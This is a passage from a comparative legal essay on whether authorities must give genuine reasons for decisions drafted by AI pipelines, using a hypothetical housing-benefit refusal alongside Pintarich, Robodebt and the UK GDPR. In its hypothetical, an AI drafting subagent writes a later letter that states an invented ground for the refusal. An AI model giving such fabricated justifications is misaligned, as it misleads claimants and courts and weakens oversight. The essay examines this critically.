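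The fuller letter the authority sent after her complaint is more dangerous for her. It arrived before any court case, so a judge would start by treating it more tolerantly. It also looks consistent with the original refusal, since both count the whole of her March pay. Only the trace would show that the stated doubt about the employer's letter played no part in the decision. If the authority has deleted the trace, a judge could well accept the invented ground.

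An explanation that the authority generates after she sues should fare much worse. The model would work from whatever files the lawyers gave it, perhaps including her claim, and could produce the strongest defence of the refusal even if nobody intended to mislead. Nobody could testify that these were the original reasons, because the official remembers comparing two numbers, the drafting subagent's original run has finished, and language models' accounts of their own outputs are unreliable in any case.

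The authority could still submit the trace itself, with a statement that the 1,850 included all of Ms K's March pay. *Ermakov* should allow this because it would clarify the original reason without replacing it, but submitting this evidence would cause the authority to lose the case.

Sales would relax the rule somewhat for automated decisions. Courts have occasionally accepted later reasons where an authority gave none at the time, and he thinks they should in principle be readier to do so when a system cannot produce reasons immediately without losing speed. He would still want courts to examine such reasons carefully, especially if the responsible official cannot personally explain the result. The argument from speed is weaker for a pipeline than for the systems he seems to have in mind, because a language model can write an explanation in seconds and the authority saves very little time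 by postponing it. Postponing it also does not help if nobody recorded what mattered to the decision.

### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. Until recently, its Article 22 resembled the EU's and generally prohibited solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four more permissive ones that rely on safeguards. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

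The new text, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*, works as follows:

- **Article 22A** treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly significant one.
- **Article 22B** restricts significant, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health. They need either explicit consent or a combination of a legal or contractual basis and a substantial public interest.
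- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for all significant, solely automated decisions based on personal data. People must be able to get information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- **Article 22D** allows a minister, with Parliament's approval, to define meaningful involvement for particular cases and to add to the safeguards.

In the EU, Ms K's authority would need a law that permits solely automated decisions. The UK's data protection rules would not require one, as long as her file contained only pay, rent and identity details. If another claimant enclosed a doctor's letter and the pipeline used it, the stricter conditions of Article 22B would apply.

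*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, does not count a system's output as a decision if the system merely applies a rule that a human has already set. For example, a shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made that decision itself, and its software just carries it out. The authority could argue the same about its limit of 1,800, but someone or something still had to work out which of Ms K's payments counted, and no human did that in advance. The ICO also lists the refusal of housing support among decisions with legal effects.

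For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects a person to review the decision while it can still change, to have the authority and discretion to change it, to understand the system's logic and limitations, and to take into account the data behind it. This has to happen in every case, so spot checks are not enough. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system reports that an employee has repeatedly been late, and the decision to issue a warning has meaningful human involvement because a manager reviews the data first. Ms K's official had the power to refuse to sign but never looked at the payslips or the employer's letter, so on the ICO's criteria the decision to refuse her looks solely automated.

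If so, Article 22C entitles her to information about the decision. The article does not define that information, but ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the same draft, says the authority must explain how and why it reached the decision about this particular person, and cannot simply repeat its general description of the system. The authority should identify the factors that contributed, and use a system whose audit trail shows the key decision points and what was considered at each. Under the draft, human intervention should come from a trained reviewer who has access to all the original facts and also considers any new evidence. Ms K could ask for such a review and point to her employer's letter, and the authority would normally have a month to respond.

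This could help her more than a lawsuit, but it still falls short of a duty to give reasons. Article 22C requires information about a decision, not a legal justification of it, so the authority might name income as the deciding factor without addressing the back-pay exception. The article also does not make a decision's validity depend on adequate information, whereas a court can quash a refusal for inadequate reasons.

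Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the right also disappears when a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the result. If the official had opened the payslips, thought about them and still made a mistake, Ms K would have no claim under Article 22C and would have to rely on the common law or her scheme's own rules. In the UK, a more careful official can therefore leave a claimant with a weaker right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids this result for the systems it covers.

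Much of this could still change. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions in September 2026 (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026), and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also asked for evidence on AI agents, including on transparency and automated decisions, between 8 October and 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answers will inform a statutory code, but the call for evidence does not itself create binding rules.

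### What courts have said about automated tools

UK courts have decided very few cases about automated tools in government. No leading judgment settles whether text from a language model can satisfy a duty to give reasons, and the closest rulings concern other duties.

The most important case is *Bridges*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. South Wales Police had used cameras to compare the faces of people in public places with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this and won on several grounds. One was the public sector equality duty, which requires authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never tried to establish, themselves or through an independent check, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. Its manufacturer would not reveal the details of its training data, for commercial reasons.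 The Court found the refusal understandable but held that it did not release the police from their own duty. Having an officer look at each match before anyone acted on it was not enough to satisfy the duty either.

*Bridges* therefore makes it hard for an authority to defend itself by saying it does not know how a purchased system behaves. It is of limited help to Ms K, because the equality duty concerns discrimination and nothing suggests that the orchestrator loses information more often for some groups than others. If tests showed that it did, for instance because people with irregular pay are more often women, she would have a much stronger case.

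*Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026) is an extradition judgment from the Administrative Court, part of the High Court, in which AI comes up only in a postscript. The Crown Prosecution Service had cited two cases that do not exist. It told the court that AI had probably generated the citations, but that the critical failing was that a lawyer had not checked the document properly. It then reviewed 78 of the same lawyer's other cases and found no similar problems. The lawyers discovered the mistake before the hearing, so it did not affect the outcome, and Mr Justice Sweeting accepted the service's apology.

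The judgment concerns lawyers' arguments, so it should not be treated as a precedent on an authority's reasons for a decision. But it shows a trained professional approving fluent text without opening the sources, when a search of the usual databases would have exposed the error. Ms K's official had less chance of noticing a problem because every number in the draft was real.

Disputes about automated systems also reach tribunals through freedom of information law. In their presentation *Decision making machines?*, the barristers Lewin and Clapp (2026) summarise *Hurfurt* (2026), a case involving the Department for Work and Pensions, as recognising a strong public interest in disclosure, although the decisions in question were not fully automated. Information obtained this way can help campaigners understand a system, but Ms K would not learn from it why she was refused.

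### Where judicial review copes and where it struggles

Sales thinks courts already have many of the legal grounds they need to review automated decisions. Whether or not a decision is automated, an authority acts unlawfully if it ignores a consideration that legislation requires it to take into account, applies a policy so rigidly that it stops considering individual cases, or lets someone else take a decision that Parliament gave to a particular person. On delegation, he advises public bodies to ask first whether they have the legal power to automate the decision, because a minister's implied power to act through civil servants does not necessarily extend to software. Judges also have long experience of reviewing technical and statistical work.

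He is less confident about procedure. Judicial review relies on written evidence, and courts rarely order authorities to disclose documents or hear witnesses in person. A claimant must sue promptly, and within three months at most, although she may need longer to find out how an opaque system works. The Administrative Court has no formal procedure for examining many claims about the same algorithm together. If a system has made thousands of unlawful decisions, the court has to find a remedy that does justice to the claimant without necessarily requiring the authority to scrap the system.

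Most of Sales's proposals would make information available earlier. Authorities already owe the court a duty of candour, which requires them to explain the relevant facts and their reasoning even where this harms their case. Sales would apply that duty before a claim begins when the challenge concerns an automated decision. He also suggests longer time limits, more expert evidence, and a shift in the burden of proof so that an authority has to explain its system when there are signs of a wider problem.

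An early duty of candour would help Ms K most, because it would require the authority to tell her about the remark if the trace still existed. Shifting the burden of proof might help less. An orchestrator that writes new instructions for every claimant can make a mistake in just one case, whereas Sales describes automated systems as applying rigid criteria uniformly and worries that they will repeat one mistake across many cases. An authority could therefore produce good test results for the system as a whole and still be unable to justify what happened to Ms K.

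Academic writers disagree about whether courts also need a stricter standard of review. Courts currently ask whether a reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had, which leaves authorities considerable latitude. According to Huq, the administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts that this test is enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests more searching review where fundamental rights or other important interests are at risk. Sales similarly mentions that the intensity of review could depend on how opaque a system is. Huq disagrees, arguing that what counts as enough information already varies with the circumstances, so an authority that relies heavily on an AI recommendation may have to inquire into the system's reliability under the existing test.

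Courts can adopt Huq's approach without a new doctrine, but it leaves much to individual judges, and Craig worries that they will defer too readily. Ms K could probably win under either approach, because the authority left her proof of back pay out of its calculation, which is unlawful however much a court defers. Her difficulty is finding out about the omission, and a stricter standard of review would help her only after she had discovered it.

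## What does Australian law require when a decision is automated?

Ms K would have no right to reasons at common law in Australia, but federal statutes would probably give her one. These statutes are written as if a person made the decision. In 2018 an Australian court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax office was not a decision, because the officer responsible had not made up his mind.

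Suppose a federal agency runs Ms K's scheme under a federal Act. State law, which varies between states, would govern help with rent from a state or council.

### Where the duty comes from

The leading case on the common law is *Osmond*, decided in 1986. The New South Wales public service had passed over John Osmond for a promotion, and the Public Service Board dismissed his appeal without explaining why. The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, held that the common law did not oblige the Board to give reasons. Chief Justice Gibbs found it difficult to see how the fairness of a decision "can be affected by what is done after the decision has been made" (quoted in Pittard, 2012).

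Gibbs's argument is weak where an official works out a decision by writing it down, but it fits Ms K's pipeline, which drafts the letter last. *Reconsidering Osmond*, a law journal article, argues that the principles of natural justice give the High Court good grounds to reconsider the rule, but acknowledges that it survived its first 30 years largely intact. Mondaq's *Everything happens for a reason* (2013) reports that the High Court restated the rule that year.

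Federal statutes give people a right to reasons for many decisions. Under section 13 of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, a person who could challenge a federal decision in court can first ask for reasons. She must write to "the person who made the decision", as the Federal Court of Australia quoted the section in a 1999 case. That person must then give her a statement of the findings on material questions of fact, the evidence behind them and the reasons for the decision. If she can appeal to the Administrative Review Tribunal, the tribunal's statute gives her a similar right.

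When another Act requires written reasons for a decision, section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 requires them to include the findings of fact and the evidence. An agency therefore cannot give only its conclusion and the rule it applied, even if the other Act mentions only "reasons". Section 25D does not itself create a duty to give reasons.

Ms K's refusal letter appears to contain everything on this list. Section 13 does not apply to a decision that already came with a complete statement, so she may be unable to request one. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (2023), she has 28 days to go to court, although the court can allow longer. If the letter contains the findings, evidence and reasons, the 28 days run from the day she receives it. If it does not, and she asks for a statement, they run from the day she receives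 the statement. She could therefore lose both the statement and the extra time if the letter is wrongly treated as complete. To prevent this, she would have to argue that the letter is incomplete because it contains no finding on back pay.

If Ms K does get to court, she can argue under the Act that the agency made an error of law or failed to take a relevant consideration into account. The Act also covers some decisions made without evidence, including those based on a particular fact that did not exist. The agency refused her because it found that her countable income was more than 1,800 a month, but she did not have that much.

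### The path of reasoning and what it leaves out

In *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013), a worker with a neck injury argued that a panel of doctors had given inadequate reasons for its opinion. A magistrates' court had referred three medical questions about his compensation claim to the panel, and a Victorian statute required the panel to give written reasons. The worker won in Victoria's Court of Appeal but lost in the High Court of Australia.

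In a case about medical panels in one state, the High Court held that a duty to give reasons requires "no more and no less" than the statute that imposes it, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 200* (2013). The statute in that case required the panel to explain the "actual path of reasoning" that led to its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether the opinion involved an error of law. The Australian Government Solicitor, the federal government's lawyers, considers many of the ruling's general comments applicable to federal decision-makers.

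A panel can fail even this modest standard. The law firm McCabes describes a later case in which a review panel found that an accident had torn cartilage in a claimant's lower spine. The panel did not explain this finding, and the insurer won in court. CommBar Matters' *Written reasons for the opinion of a Medical Panel* notes that under *Wingfoot*, a panel's failure to explain its path of reasoning is itself an error of law.

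Ms K's letter gives only the last step of the reasoning. One more sentence listing the payments that made up the 1,850 would have revealed the mistake to her and to a court.

A missing finding can sometimes help the person affected by a decision. *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Yusuf* (2001), a High Court of Australia case, concerned Fathia Yusuf, a Somali woman from the Abaskul clan who had applied for protection as a refugee. She described three attacks by members of the Hawiye clan: a raid on her home, after which her husband fled, and two assaults when she went out to shop. The Refugee Review Tribunal accepted that the assaults had happened but made no finding about the raid, and it refused her claim. The Federal Court set the refusal aside because the tribunal had not made a finding on an important fact.

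The High Court disagreed. The statute required the tribunal to set out its findings on material questions of fact, and three of the judges reasoned that such a requirement "focuses upon the subjective thought processes of the decision-maker." The tribunal had to record only the findings it had made, even if a court might think others important.

The same judges explained why such a record is still useful. If a statement of reasons does not mention something, a court may infer that the tribunal did not consider it material. That inference can show that the decision was unlawful, because a tribunal that ignores relevant material exceeds its powers. Ms Yusuf still lost. The judges read the tribunal's reasons as accepting that there had been only two attacks, which was at worst a mistake of fact. The tribunal had also found that the Hawiye were not targeting her clan, which could explain why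 it did not discuss the raid in detail.

Ms K's position is stronger because her scheme makes back pay legally relevant. If the agency did not consider back pay material, it either misunderstood the exception or overlooked it. The agency could point out that it said it had taken the employer's letter into account, but referring to a document is not the same as making a finding. If an official had doubted the letter, the reasons should have recorded the doubt. Chief Justice Gleeson observed in *Yusuf* that the absence of a finding from the reasons indicates that the tribunal did not make one.

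The inference works only if the statement is an honest record. If Ms K asks for reasons under section 13 and the agency has the drafting subagent write the reply, it will probably discuss back pay because she has now raised it. A court would then have no omission from which to draw the inference.

An honest statement from the official who signed the refusal would say only that the proposed figure was above the limit. Under the reasoning in *Yusuf*, that might well be an acceptable record of what the official considered material. It would also give Ms K most of what she needs to have the refusal set aside.

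### Pintarich and the letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich filed several years' tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him that he owed about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and an officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the request with both men by telephone. Mr Pintarich wanted the outcome in writing so that he could borrow the money.

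On 8 December the office sent Mr Pintarich a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. It opened with thanks for his promise to pay his outstanding account and continued, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43". According to the letter, this payout figure included estimated interest up to 30 January 2015. His bank lent him money after seeing the letter, and he paid the full amount on the due date.

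The office later told Mr Pintarich that it had issued the letter in error and that he still owed most of the interest. Mr Celantano testified that he had typed details into a template for bulk letters, one of hundreds, and that the system had generated the letter and sent it from another location. He had not read it. He had meant only to give Mr Pintarich time to pay the tax, and he could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. He also wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much interest.

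In 2016 the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest. Mr Pintarich argued that it had no power to make this decision because it had already decided the matter in the 2014 letter. The Federal Court of Australia ruled against him by two judges to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

All three judges agreed that, on its natural reading, the letter promised to accept the lump sum in full settlement. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Mr Celantano had reached a conclusion about the payment date but not about the interest, so the letter did not express a decision to cancel it.

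*Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (AUSPUBLAW, 2018) explains that the majority took this test from *Semunigus*, an earlier refugee case. In that case, a tribunal member had certainly made up his mind, and the dispute was about when his decision became final. The majority saw no reason not to apply the test where there was no mental process, but accepted that it might not suit every issue.

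They also accepted that the result might seem unfair, and that people might no longer be able to rely on official letters. But they said the situation was unlikely to arise often, and that an agency would usually need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a conclusion. Mr Pintarich tried to argue on appeal that the letter bound the office as a contract or a promise, but the court ruled that he had raised this too late.

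Justice Kerr dissented. He agreed that a decision usually involves a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past" as agencies automate. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Mr Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, was doing his ordinary job and meant to send a letter. Justice Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it unread. He said it would "turn on its head fundamental principles of administrative law" if an agency could disown such a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He doubted the problem would stay rare, because human and automated work now depend so closely on each other.

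The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports that the tax office regards the majority's view as consistent with earlier authority.

### When no person forms a conclusion

If Ms K's agency removed the official and sent the pipeline's letters automatically, then on the majority's test nobody would have reached a conclusion about her claim, and the letter would probably not be a decision. Section 13 gives her a right to reasons only for a decision, and the main grounds of review also depend on one. Without a decision, she could not require the agency to explain the refusal or challenge it in the ordinary way.

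If nobody has decided her claim, the agency has not done its duty to decide it, and she could still sue over unreasonable delay under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act. A court could order the agency to make a proper decision. That might serve her better than an explanation of the first letter, but she would have to realise that the letter was not a decision, even though it was headed as a refusal.

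The test is harsher on people who receive a favourable outcome. If the pipeline had granted Ms K's claim, the agency could later say that no one had decided it and ask for the money back, much as the tax office did with Mr Pintarich. In practice, an agency would hesitate to argue this because it would undermine every other letter from the same system.

The agency could try to distinguish *Pintarich* on the ground that managers who introduce a pipeline intend it to settle claims, whereas Mr Celantano's letter departed from what he intended. But the managers' conclusion concerns claims in general, and the majority looked for a conclusion about the particular request. The majority also accepted the findings of the trial judge, who had wanted the decision-maker to consider the application and the arguments made for it.

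If the official's signature is restored, the refusal probably passes the majority's test, because the official concluded that Ms K's claim should fail. Unlike Mr Celantano, who dealt with one request but not another, the official dealt with Ms K's only request, although badly. The Australian cases about personal consideration, *Tickner* and *Carrascalao*, are relevant to the separate question of whether so little thought is enough.

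On Justice Kerr's approach, Ms K has a decision with or without the signature, because the agency sent the letter in its own name through its normal process. She can therefore ask for reasons and go to court. But he explained only when a letter counts as a decision, not where its reasons come from. If reasons record someone's thought processes, as the High Court held in *Yusuf*, an automated refusal involves no thought processes to record. A court that followed him would have to either treat the pipeline's processing as the reasoning or find that the agency had breached section 13 because it could not supply a proper statement.

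The majority's test avoids this gap because every decision comes from a person who can be asked about it, but it disadvantages people who trusted an official letter. Justice Kerr's approach seems better suited to pipelines because it puts the risk on the agency, which chose the system and can check what it sends out. However, his approach needs a further rule about reasons, which Australian courts have not yet supplied.

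In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025), the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that people should stay involved in most decisions and should often have to state the grounds themselves, because generative AI can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as an online application for a fishing licence, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person. A refusal of housing benefit has much higher stakes, and the back pay made Ms K's claim less simple than it looked.

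### Statutes that name an author

Parliament can avoid the problem of the missing mental process by providing that a computer's output counts as an official's decision. Lawyers call this deeming. Justice Kerr gave the example of section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. Social security law similarly lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. The Migration Act does the same for the immigration minister.

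If such a provision covered Ms K's scheme, an automatic refusal would count as a decision even under the majority's test. She would know whose decision it was and could send her request for reasons to the department head.

It is less clear what the department head would have to write back. On a narrow reading, Parliament has deemed the department head to have made the decision, but not to have thought about Ms K's payslips, so the statement would have no real thought processes to record. On a broader reading, the steps the program took also count as the department head's reasoning, so the statement would have to describe them, and a court could infer that whatever the program left out was not considered material. The broader reading makes better sense of section 13, because under the narrow one, a provision meant to make automated decisions valid would also make them impossible to explain.

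For a program with fixed rules, staff can prepare a statement of reasons from the rules and the person's data. For Ms K's refusal, they would also need the trace, and if the agency had deleted it, they could only guess at the reasons. A deeming provision therefore establishes who legally made the decision, but staff can give the reasons for it only if the agency has kept an adequate record.

These provisions may not cover every decision that involves an orchestrator. Social security law requires the program to be under the department head's control. An agency clearly controls a program when its staff wrote every rule. It has less control over an orchestrator that writes new instructions for each claimant, and a claimant could argue that Parliament did not have such a system in mind. The provisions also apply only when the program makes the decision. In Ms K's actual case, an official signed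 the refusal, so the agency would probably have to treat it as the official's decision and explain it on that basis.

### New Zealand looks at who runs the system

*Yorston v Attorney-General*, decided by the New Zealand Court of Appeal in February 2026, concerned a computer-generated report of Allan Yorston's criminal convictions. The Ministry of Justice had given him the report, which contained the wrong dates. Whenever a court sentenced someone, the software replaced the date of conviction with the date of sentence. Mr Yorston believed that officials had falsified his record, and he sought judicial review.

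The High Court, where the case began, held that it had no jurisdiction. It regarded producing the report as "essentially mechanical", with no decision or use of public power for a judge to review. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that the Ministry operated, managed and oversaw the system and so was ultimately responsible for its accuracy, and that producing the reports was an exercise of executive power that "must be amenable to review".

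The judges in *Pintarich* examined what one officer had been thinking, whereas in *Yorston* it did not matter that nobody had thought about the dates. If an Australian court took the *Yorston* approach to Ms K's automatic refusal, the agency could not avoid review by showing that no person had formed a view.

Mr Yorston lost his appeal because the Ministry had already corrected the errors, leaving nothing for the court to order. The Court of Appeal also left open how closely judges should examine a mechanical process. Simpson Grierson's *Automation under review*, a law firm's commentary, reads the case as a warning to agencies that use AI but notes that the court did not finally decide the point. In July the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused permission for a further appeal in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), but did not question the view that the reports were open to review. New Zealand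 judgments do not bind Australian courts, which also apply a statute whose central term is "decision".

Mr Yorston did not get a full explanation either, which shows that a court can hold an agency responsible for a system without finding out what went wrong inside it. The Court of Appeal was concerned that two different reports from the same system had contained errors, and wanted to know why. The government's lawyer could not explain the errors, because the issue had not been the focus of the appeal.

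### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's best-known failure of automation, used simple arithmetic and no AI. From 2015, the federal government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If a recipient did not supply payslips or other details, the system spread the annual income evenly across fortnights. The government demanded repayment where these averages suggested that the person had been overpaid.

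Entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight. Someone who worked for half the year and lawfully claimed benefits for the other half could appear to have earned a wage all year. The letters did not make this method clear, and recipients had to find payslips, sometimes years old, to disprove the debts.

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring its demand invalid because the averaged income could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the money. Because both sides had agreed to the orders, the court did not write a full judgment about the scheme. A later class action established that the government had unlawfully claimed more than $1.7 billion from over 430,000 people.

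Letters that explained the calculation would not have made these debts lawful. Social security law already had a provision treating a calculation as the department head's decision, but that provision did not supply the evidence the decision needed. The explanation might, however, have exposed the scheme much earlier. A recipient who read that the department had divided her annual income by 26 could have seen at once that the result was wrong, because she had not worked in most of those fortnights.

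In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review. It also said that departments should state on their websites that they use automation, explain in plain language how it works, and make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. The commission recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

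These proposals suit a system that applies one bad rule to everyone. An expert who saw Robodebt's averaging rule could have identified the flaw without opening any claimant's file. An auditor could have found Ms K's problem only by comparing what individual subagents received with what was in the claimants' files.

### What is changing

From 10 December 2026, the federal Privacy Act will require federal agencies and many businesses to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they use computer programs to make or help make, and the kinds of personal information involved. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could significantly affect people's rights or interests.

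The duties apply even when a human is involved, so an agency could not avoid them by having an official sign each letter. They are therefore broader than the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions. But they require only a general description, which would include nothing about Ms K's own claim.

A general statute on automated decisions is still only a proposal, though it would be the natural place for a right to an individual explanation. The government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendation to consider such a statute, and in November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department opened a consultation on what safeguards it should contain. Parliament could use it to settle whether a deemed decision must come with the program's actual reasoning. Until then, the answer depends on section 13, the wording of each deeming provision and court judgments about human decision-makers.

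An algorithm already sets funding levels under Support at Home, a federal aged care programme that began in November 2025. It uses the answers that assessors enter in a standard assessment tool about an older person's needs. Critics objected that assessors could not override a result they thought wrong. The reasons for a funding level in such a system are the answers entered and the rule that turned them into a level, so an assessor who explains only their professional opinion of the person has not given those reasons. An applicant needs to see both the answers and the rule to know which to dispute.

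Disability groups have raised similar concerns about plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. In 2025, the agency that runs the scheme chose a tool called I-CAN to assess support needs, and it intends to calculate budgets from the results. The groups fear that participants will receive budgets they cannot trace to their circumstances or effectively appeal. If legislation fixes the method of calculation, the agency can give the method as its legal reason, and most disputes will be about what the assessor entered, which participants would then need to see.

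## Must the stated reasons be the ones that produced the decision?

Suppose the scheme excludes tenants who rent from close relatives, and the authority discovers from its files, after Ms K complains, that her landlord is her sister. The authority now has a sound ground for refusing her, but it played no part in the refusal because nobody had noticed the relationship. Philosophers would call this ground a justifying reason, which is a consideration that supports an act whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is one that someone did act on. The official's motivating reason for refusing Ms K was that 1,850 is more than 1,800, which was a bad reason because the scheme does not count back pay.

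A letter can give a reason that would justify a decision but did not produce it. If the authority now wrote that it had refused Ms K because she rents from her sister, it would be citing a true fact and a legal ground for refusal, but that was not why it refused her. The fuller letter sent after her complaint also gave a reason that had not produced the decision, and its doubt about her employer's letter was unfounded.

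The missing remark about back pay fits neither description. Its absence caused the refusal, but nobody weighed the remark for or against her claim. The same could happen in a paper file if one page stuck to the back of another. A letter that gave only the official's motivating reason would be truthful but would omit this cause, so a rule requiring genuine reasons must also specify how far back in the process it applies.

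### The case for requiring the real reasons

Section 39 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act requires an authority to state the main grounds that "moved" it to its decision. Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, argues that this verb refers to a personal act of thought, and that reproducing a system's output is not one. On this reading, an official who signs an AI draft without reviewing its substance complies with section 39 in form only, because the grounds in the draft did not move her. Huck would say this even if a person would have written the same draft word for word, because he thinks only a human can take responsibility for a binding decision.

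He also argues that asking a model to explain its criteria is not enough, because this produces at best a description of the system, not a legal justification. The authority has to explain in legal terms what the AI contributed and how its recommendation influenced the decision. Prompts and settings that shape the selection of relevant facts form part of the grounds, and an authority may not let the outcome be predetermined by anything it could not state as a reason. Ms K's refusal would fail this test, because no authority could defend counting her back pay on the ground that one program did not pass a remark to another.

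Huck's point about personal thought is less convincing. The act refers to the grounds that moved the authority, and an authority acts through many people. In a paper office, a colleague's calculation could be one of those grounds even if the official who signed never redid it. By that standard, the figure of 1,850 was one of the grounds in Ms K's case, and the letter reported it correctly. Huck's principle about the selection of facts is more useful for pipelines. However, he writes about the settings with which an authority deploys a system, whereas the orchestrator wrote its instruction for Ms K's case alone.

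US law focuses on when the reasons were given. In *SEC v Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had prevented a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. It relied on principles it thought courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that they had not. The Commission might have had other grounds, but the Court would judge the order only on those "upon which the record discloses that its action was based" (quoted in Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result on different grounds, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

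Ms K's authority could also withdraw the refusal, decide again and refuse her because she rents from her sister. Deciding again would serve a purpose, even if it looked like a waste of time, because she could answer the new ground before the authority relied on it to refuse her the benefit. She might show, for example, that the authority had confused two people with the same surname.

The Supreme Court restated in 2020 that an agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not supply a new one. The rule in England under *Ermakov* is similar. Brandes reports that the Court justified the rule on the grounds that it makes agencies more accountable and spares courts and the people who sue from having to deal with reasons that keep changing.

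*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) cites *Chenery* for the principle that agencies must give their true reasons. Strictly, though, the rule holds an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, which may be false. It would stop Ms K's authority from relying in court on her sister, but it would not reveal that the original letter's assurance about her employer's evidence was false.

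In 2019, the Supreme Court did examine whether a reason given at the time of the decision was the real one. The government had said it was adding a citizenship question to the census because it needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The Court concluded from the evidence that this explanation was contrived, and sent the decision back. Judges rarely see so much evidence of an official's motives, but they could often have comparable evidence of what an AI pipeline did if authorities kept its traces.

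English law similarly distinguishes the process behind a decision from the grounds for it. According to Brandes, Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) separates explanations of how a public body made a decision from reasons why it made it, and warns that public bodies may offer after-the-fact justifications. Cobbe adds that the law may need a way for a named decision-maker to show that she did not simply adopt a system's output.

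Ms K needs both a reason and an account of how the authority arrived at 1,850. Her letter gave only a reason. A trace can show every handoff between agents without identifying a legal ground that anyone relied on. The path of reasoning that *Wingfoot* requires would connect the reason to the steps that produced the figure.

### Is the ordinary human standard enough?

Slosser compared a model's inner workings to a caseworker's brain and would require the same explanation from a model as from a caseworker. This view depends on separating causal explanation, which describes the mechanism that produced a result, from legal explanation, which connects the facts of the case to the rules. An authority could describe the mechanism perfectly without telling the applicant which condition she had failed to meet. Supporters of a single standard add that the detail of an explanation should depend on how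 seriously the decision affects someone, not on whether a machine was involved.

Some of them have proposed what they call an administrative Turing test. A caseworker and an AI system would each draft a decision on the same case, and a senior official would finalise the more convincing draft without knowing who or what had written it. This would compare the quality of the two justifications, not their truth. The test might still have protected Ms K, because the work would have been done twice. A caseworker who read her file would probably have noticed the back pay, and the senior official would then have had two drafts with opposite outcomes.

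Human decision-makers may not invent reasons either. Danish law, which supporters of this view use as a starting point, requires an explanation to be truthful. A caseworker who refused a claim and then made up a doubt about an employer's letter would breach that duty. Equal treatment spares an authority from explaining a model's numerical weights, but it does not excuse the drafting subagent's second letter. Slosser and Huck disagree less on this point than they first appear to.

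*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) argues that trust should depend on whether people can verify a system's output, not on whether its reasoning was authentic. The paper describes medical decision rules that software checks against formal constraints. Whether a rule satisfies those constraints does not depend on what the expert who set them was thinking.

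How much such a check would help Ms K depends on what the software compares. A check of the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong. A check of the result against all the extracted facts could have caught the error, but only if a designer had foreseen that a remark might go missing between two subagents. Even a complete check would show her only that the outcome was right, and she needs to know why in order to accept the refusal or change her circumstances.

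Genuine reasons are not always enough for that purpose either. US credit rules require lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and according to official guidance, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) points out that a notice can follow this guidance and still be useless if it omits other reasons that would each have led to a refusal. Suppose the authority had known about Ms K's sister from the start but mentioned only her income. The letter would have been truthful but incomplete, and Ms K could have spent weeks proving her back pay only to lose again.

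### Principles, second looks and audits

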